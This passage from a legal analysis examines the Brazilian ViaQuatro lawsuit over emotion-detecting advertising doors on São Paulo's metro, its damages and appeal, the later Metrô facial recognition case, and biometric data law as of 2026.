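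Conceição did not explain why R$100,000 was the right figure. She accepted Idec's starting point and could have applied a lower percentage to it, but she named none. She wrote that the sum should punish ViaQuatro and discourage others. Whether it could do so depends on how much LG and Hypera Pharma paid for the doors, which the parties never established.

On top of the award, ViaQuatro owed interest of 1% a month from the day it received formal notice of the lawsuit, probably in late 2018. This would have added roughly R$30,000 by the time of the judgment. ViaQuatro also had to pay legal fees of 10% of the award to Idec and R$5,000 to the Public Defender's Office. Idec owed nothing, although it had lost almost all of its claim for money.

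### The appeal of 2023

According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, both sides appealed. On 10 May 2023, the São Paulo Court of Justice (TJSP) ruled against ViaQuatro again and raised the damages to R$500,000 at the request of Idec, the public defenders and the prosecutors. Idec says the money was again to go to the Fund for the Defense of Diffuse Rights (FDD), so passengers would receive none of it.

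| | Amount | Share of Idec's request | Equivalent in days of the R$50,000 penalty | Amount per person, for 350,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idec's minimum request | R$100 million | 100% | 2,000 | R$286 |
| Judgment of 2021 | R$100,000 | 0.1% | 2 | R$0.29 |
| Appeal of 2023 | R$500,000 | 0.5% | 10 | R$1.43 |

The 350,000 people are those who entered the three best-documented stations on an average weekday in 2018. Many were the same commuters each day, but over several months the cameras must have filmed more than 350,000 different people, so the amounts per person are probably too high.

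The daily penalty, unlike the damages, was meant to make disobeying the injunction more expensive than complying with it. Even so, both damages awards look small by comparison. If ViaQuatro had left its cameras on after the injunction, it would have owed more in penalties after eleven days than the TJSP ordered it to pay for months of filming passengers.

The only source for the TJSP's reasons is a short statement of 12 May 2023 from Idec, the winning side. Idec reported that the court thought the compensation should be higher, but did not say why. It called the award a "fine", although the money is compensation, and described the doors as facial recognition, as it generally did. The statement is not evidence that the TJSP found that the doors had identified anyone.

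Idec's lawyer Fracca said the decision proved that companies must handle consumers' biometric data ethically and with prior consent, so the consent order probably survived the appeal. It is less clear whether the appeal judges agreed with Conceição that detection alone involves biometric data, or upheld the result under consumer law and left that question open.

Idec noted that ViaQuatro could still appeal. An appeal would have gone to the STJ, or to the Supreme Federal Court on a constitutional question. No record of a further appeal has been found, but one may have been filed, so the final status of the case is unknown.

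## What the case has meant for Brazilian law

The 2023 decision legally binds only ViaQuatro, although Idec's lawyer described it as if it set a rule for companies in general. If the operator of another metro line installed the same doors, it would not be disobeying the court, but it would probably be breaking the same laws.

### Whom the ruling binds

Brazilian judges mainly apply statutes, and most earlier rulings are only persuasive. Article 927 of the Civil Procedure Code lists the decisions judges must follow. These include Supreme Federal Court rulings on whether a statute is constitutional, and rulings in special procedures that let a court settle one question for many similar cases. A TJSP decision on an ordinary appeal is not on the list, so other chambers of the TJSP and judges in Rio de Janeiro may disagree with it. The Code requires judges to give reasons when they depart from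 a precedent that a party has cited, but lawyers dispute whether this covers persuasive rulings.

Under article 103 of the Consumer Defence Code, a successful public civil action benefits everyone in the affected group, so passengers with no connection to Idec can rely on the ruling. Once it is final, a passenger could also use it to claim individual compensation. She would still have to prove that a camera had filmed her, which would be hard because ViaQuatro says it kept no records of individuals.

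A ruling from the STJ would have carried much more weight with other courts. If ViaQuatro never appealed to the STJ, it may have spared other advertisers a worse precedent.

### Reception

Columbia Global Freedom of Expression calls the lawsuit the first case involving facial recognition in public transport, without specifying whether it means in Brazil or in the world. It credits the trial court with expanding privacy rights by rejecting the argument that face detection needed no data protection, but it left the section on the case's significance blank.

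Calling the case the "first" is also a slight overstatement. Another court had already dismissed a suit that three people brought over the same doors, and the doors used facial recognition only in the broad sense of the term that Access Now preferred. Idec's case is still notable as probably the first collective victory of its kind in Brazil.

Brazilian lawyers teach the case. In *Reconhecimento facial*, a lecture to São Paulo's public defenders, Souza and Zanatta (2023) listed it as one of four paradigm cases on facial recognition in civil and consumer law. The others concerned the clothing chain Hering, the health insurer Hapvida and the state company Metrô. The listing is weak evidence of independent approval, because Zanatta was working on digital rights at Idec when ViaQuatro installed the doors, and the public defenders were Idec's co-plaintiffs. It also does not imply agreement with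 Judge Conceição's reasoning about biometric data.

Some academic attention has moved to the Metrô case, where the possible consequences for passengers include arrest. In a University of Brasília thesis, Mendonça (2024) used the case to ask whether facial recognition would worsen violations of fundamental rights in criminal prosecutions.

### The lawsuit over Metrô's security cameras

In March 2022 Idec went back to court, this time against Metrô, which runs most of the network. Its co-plaintiffs were the state and federal public defenders and two civil society groups, Intervozes and Artigo 19 Brasil. Metrô had put out a tender in 2019 for a new surveillance system on Lines 1, 2 and 3, with software that could compare passengers' faces with a database.

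The plaintiffs were better prepared than Idec had been in 2018. They had first brought a separate action to obtain evidence, and the court made Metrô hand over technical documents. Three researchers then analysed these in a report coordinated by Roberto Hirata Jr., a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo. They concluded that the system could track people through the stations, and that Metrô had not specified which faces would train the software or how it would balance missed matches against false ones.

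According to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use*, the groups went to court for information around February 2020, more than a year before Conceição's judgment. Their request was therefore probably not a lesson from the ViaQuatro case, in which no court-appointed expert examined the doors.

The Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo (2022) and its co-plaintiffs cite the judgment itself once in their roughly 70-page complaint. On page 46, they call it a ruling in an "analogous case" and end an argument about consumer law by quoting Conceição's finding that ViaQuatro had violated image rights, the rules on sensitive data and consumers' basic rights. They did not need her more doubtful view that mere detection involves biometric data, because Metrô's software could match faces. They also left out her remark that filming passengers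 for security may be necessary, which Metrô could have quoted against them.

The same chapter probably contains another trace of the earlier lawsuit. The plaintiffs refer to the risks of collecting a passenger's "emotion", although nobody alleged that Metrô's cameras read emotions. The lawyers presumably adapted a passage written about ViaQuatro's doors.

However, the plaintiffs changed their approach to damages. Idec's calculation from passenger numbers had failed in 2021, and this time they asked for at least R$42,798,438.63, the price Metrô had agreed to pay for the system. (Their summary gives a figure R$519,000 lower, probably a typing error.) They noted that even R$1,000 for each of Metrô's 4 million daily users would come to R$4 billion, more than the company could pay. A judge can look up the contract price, but what Metrô spent has little to do with how much harm the cameras did.

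The plaintiffs also relied less on consent. They asked for a complete ban on facial recognition in the stations, and for individual written consent only if the judge refused the ban. They argued that consent could hardly work anyway, because a passenger who withdrew it could keep her face out of the cameras' view only by giving up the metro. The same difficulty applies to the order requiring consent in the ViaQuatro case.

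### From the injunction to the inauguration

Judge Cynthia Thomé ruled on the request for urgent relief on 22 March 2022. Her order, published by the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022), let Metrô install the system but not use it to capture or process passengers' biometric data for facial recognition. She found that Metrô had given no precise information about how it would store data or use the software, and that the system might affect fundamental rights. She weighed this against Metrô's valid contract, its heavy investment, and the irreversible losses that stopping the installation could cause.

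Global Voices wrote that the system had been in use since early 2020, but Thomé found that facial recognition was not yet running. The plaintiffs had claimed it was running, citing press reports of 91 cameras with the technology at three stations on Line 3. Global Voices and Thomé could both be right if Metrô had installed the cameras but not turned on the matching software.

Metrô appealed. On 12 April Maria Laura Tavares, the appeal judge in charge of the case, declined to suspend the order. In her provisional decision, also from the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022), she reasoned that the order did Metrô no harm while the system was not operating, and that the court could wait to hear the other side. Neither Tavares nor Thomé mentioned the ViaQuatro judgment, though the complaint before Thomé quoted it.

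Later that year Tavares's chamber granted Metrô's appeal against the urgent order and allowed it to operate the system, according to the law firm BMA (2022). Metrô inaugurated the system on Line 3 in November 2022. The chamber ruled only on the urgent order, so it did not settle whether the cameras are lawful. No later ruling has been found, and the main claim may still be undecided.

Sheila de Carvalho of Artigo 19 told Global Voices that the Metrô case could have a national impact on how courts apply the LGPD. The ViaQuatro ruling seems to have contributed little to such an impact. The plaintiffs quoted it, but there is no evidence that it influenced either judge.

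### Did the security purpose make the difference?

Metrô could use a defence that was not available to ViaQuatro. The LGPD does not apply to data that an organisation processes exclusively for public security or for investigating crimes. It leaves such processing to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when the plaintiffs sued.

The plaintiffs replied that Metrô is a transport company and that the Constitution does not list it among the bodies responsible for public security. Metrô claimed authority over security on its own premises under Law 6,149 of 1974. That law may allow its guards to remove a thief from a platform, but it is less clear that it makes the company a security authority under a data protection law passed in 2018.

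The word "exclusively" is a further problem for Metrô. It told Thomé that the system would process personal data for security "most of the time", and on appeal it added that the new equipment would help it decide when to add trains or slow down escalators. These uses are sensible, but they are not public security, so the LGPD should apply to any personal data involved. Metrô's fallback argument was that consent is only one of the grounds on which the LGPD allows the use of sensitive data. This is correct, but it better supports using such data to find missing children than to sell advertisements.

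The purpose of a system also affects how much its mistakes matter. If ViaQuatro's software mistook a frown for a smile, an advertiser got a slightly wrong total, but police may stop a passenger whom Metrô's software mistakes for a wanted man. Wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 of 4 million daily passengers would cause 400 false alarms a day. The researchers expected more of these errors for people with dark skin. They also thought the software would work poorly on children, whose faces change quickly, which weakens the argument about missing children.

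The security purpose probably helped Metrô, but the known reasons do not show that it decided the matter. Thomé was unimpressed by it, writing that using the system to serve public bodies was so far "mere conjecture", which she saw as a sign of how insecure the project was. By BMA's account, the appeal chamber found that certain requirements were missing, presumably those for urgent relief. Timing is at least as good an explanation, since ViaQuatro was already filming passengers when Idec sued, while Metrô could say that its system had not started.

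ViaQuatro may not detect passengers' emotions on Line 4 without their consent, but a passenger who changes to Line 3 enters a station where Metrô has installed software that can search for her by face.

### The same doors in December 2026

An operator that used ViaQuatro's doors today would face more legal restrictions than ViaQuatro did in 2018. The LGPD is fully in force, and in 2022 Congress added data protection to the fundamental rights in the Constitution. The national data protection authority (ANPD) can fine a company 2% of its Brazilian revenue, up to a limit of R$50 million per violation, which is a hundred times the damages the TJSP awarded. The duty to inform consumers has not changed, so using the doors without telling passengers would be unlawful even if the software processed no sensitive data.

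It remains unsettled whether a brief measurement of an unidentified face counts as sensitive data. The LGPD's definition has not changed, and other courts may read it differently than Conceição did. Brasil de Fato's *Como suas fotos são armazenadas?* (2026) reports that Idec launched a campaign for rules on facial biometrics in June 2026. Idec would need such a campaign less if its victory had settled the question.

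Recent disputes have focused more on what makes consent valid. In January 2025 the ANPD ordered Tools for Humanity, a company that scans people's irises to prove they are human, to stop paying Brazilians for the scans, because payment could compromise free consent. In July 2026 São Paulo's prosecutors brought a public civil action against the company and Amazon's Brazilian cloud business. They asked the court to declare it abusive to collect biometric data for a financial reward and to ban the practice (Veja São Paulo, *MP processa empresas em R$ 240 milhões por escaneamento de íris*, 2026). They also want the data deleted and R$240 million in collective damages (Jornal de Brasília, *MPSP processa empresas por coleta de íris em São Paulo*, 2026).

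The iris-scan case resembles the ViaQuatro case, but nothing indicates that the prosecutors relied on ViaQuatro. ViaQuatro gave its passengers no choice, whereas the people who sold their iris scans agreed to the sale, and the prosecutors object to how the company obtained that agreement. If the prosecutors win, a metro operator would have trouble making its doors lawful by offering a cheaper fare to passengers who opt in, because the discount would put the most pressure on those who can least afford to refuse it.

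The prosecutors are also seeking the kind of evidence that nobody obtained from AdMobilize. They asked for urgent orders to preserve all data and records, produce the contracts and technical reports on storage, and identify which Amazon company hosts the data, according to *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026).

A second parallel comes from the state of Paraná, where schools' use of facial recognition to take attendance was suspended in August 2026 after questions about data protection (Brasil de Fato, *Uso de reconhecimento facial para registrar presença de alunos é suspenso*, 2026). Pupils have even less freedom to stay away from school than commuters have to avoid Line 4, so the same doubt applies to their consent, or their parents'. Unlike the doors, an attendance system has to identify each child. It also serves a public purpose, but it was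 still suspended.

A future law may deal with emotion recognition directly. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023, a general law on artificial intelligence, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which may change the text. It does not appear to have become law since. The Senate's version does not ban emotion recognition, but it puts biometric identification and authentication systems that recognise emotions in a high-risk category, which would bring duties such as impact assessments. ViaQuatro's lawyers would probably argue that the doors neither identified nor authenticated anyone, which would reopen the earlier dispute about detection.

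The law has already gone further for children. Law 15,211 of 2025, on the protection of children in digital environments, prohibits using emotional analysis to direct advertising at them. This is close to what Instituto Alana wanted in 2019. But the law covers digital products and services that children are likely to use, and a court would have to decide whether a platform door is one of them.
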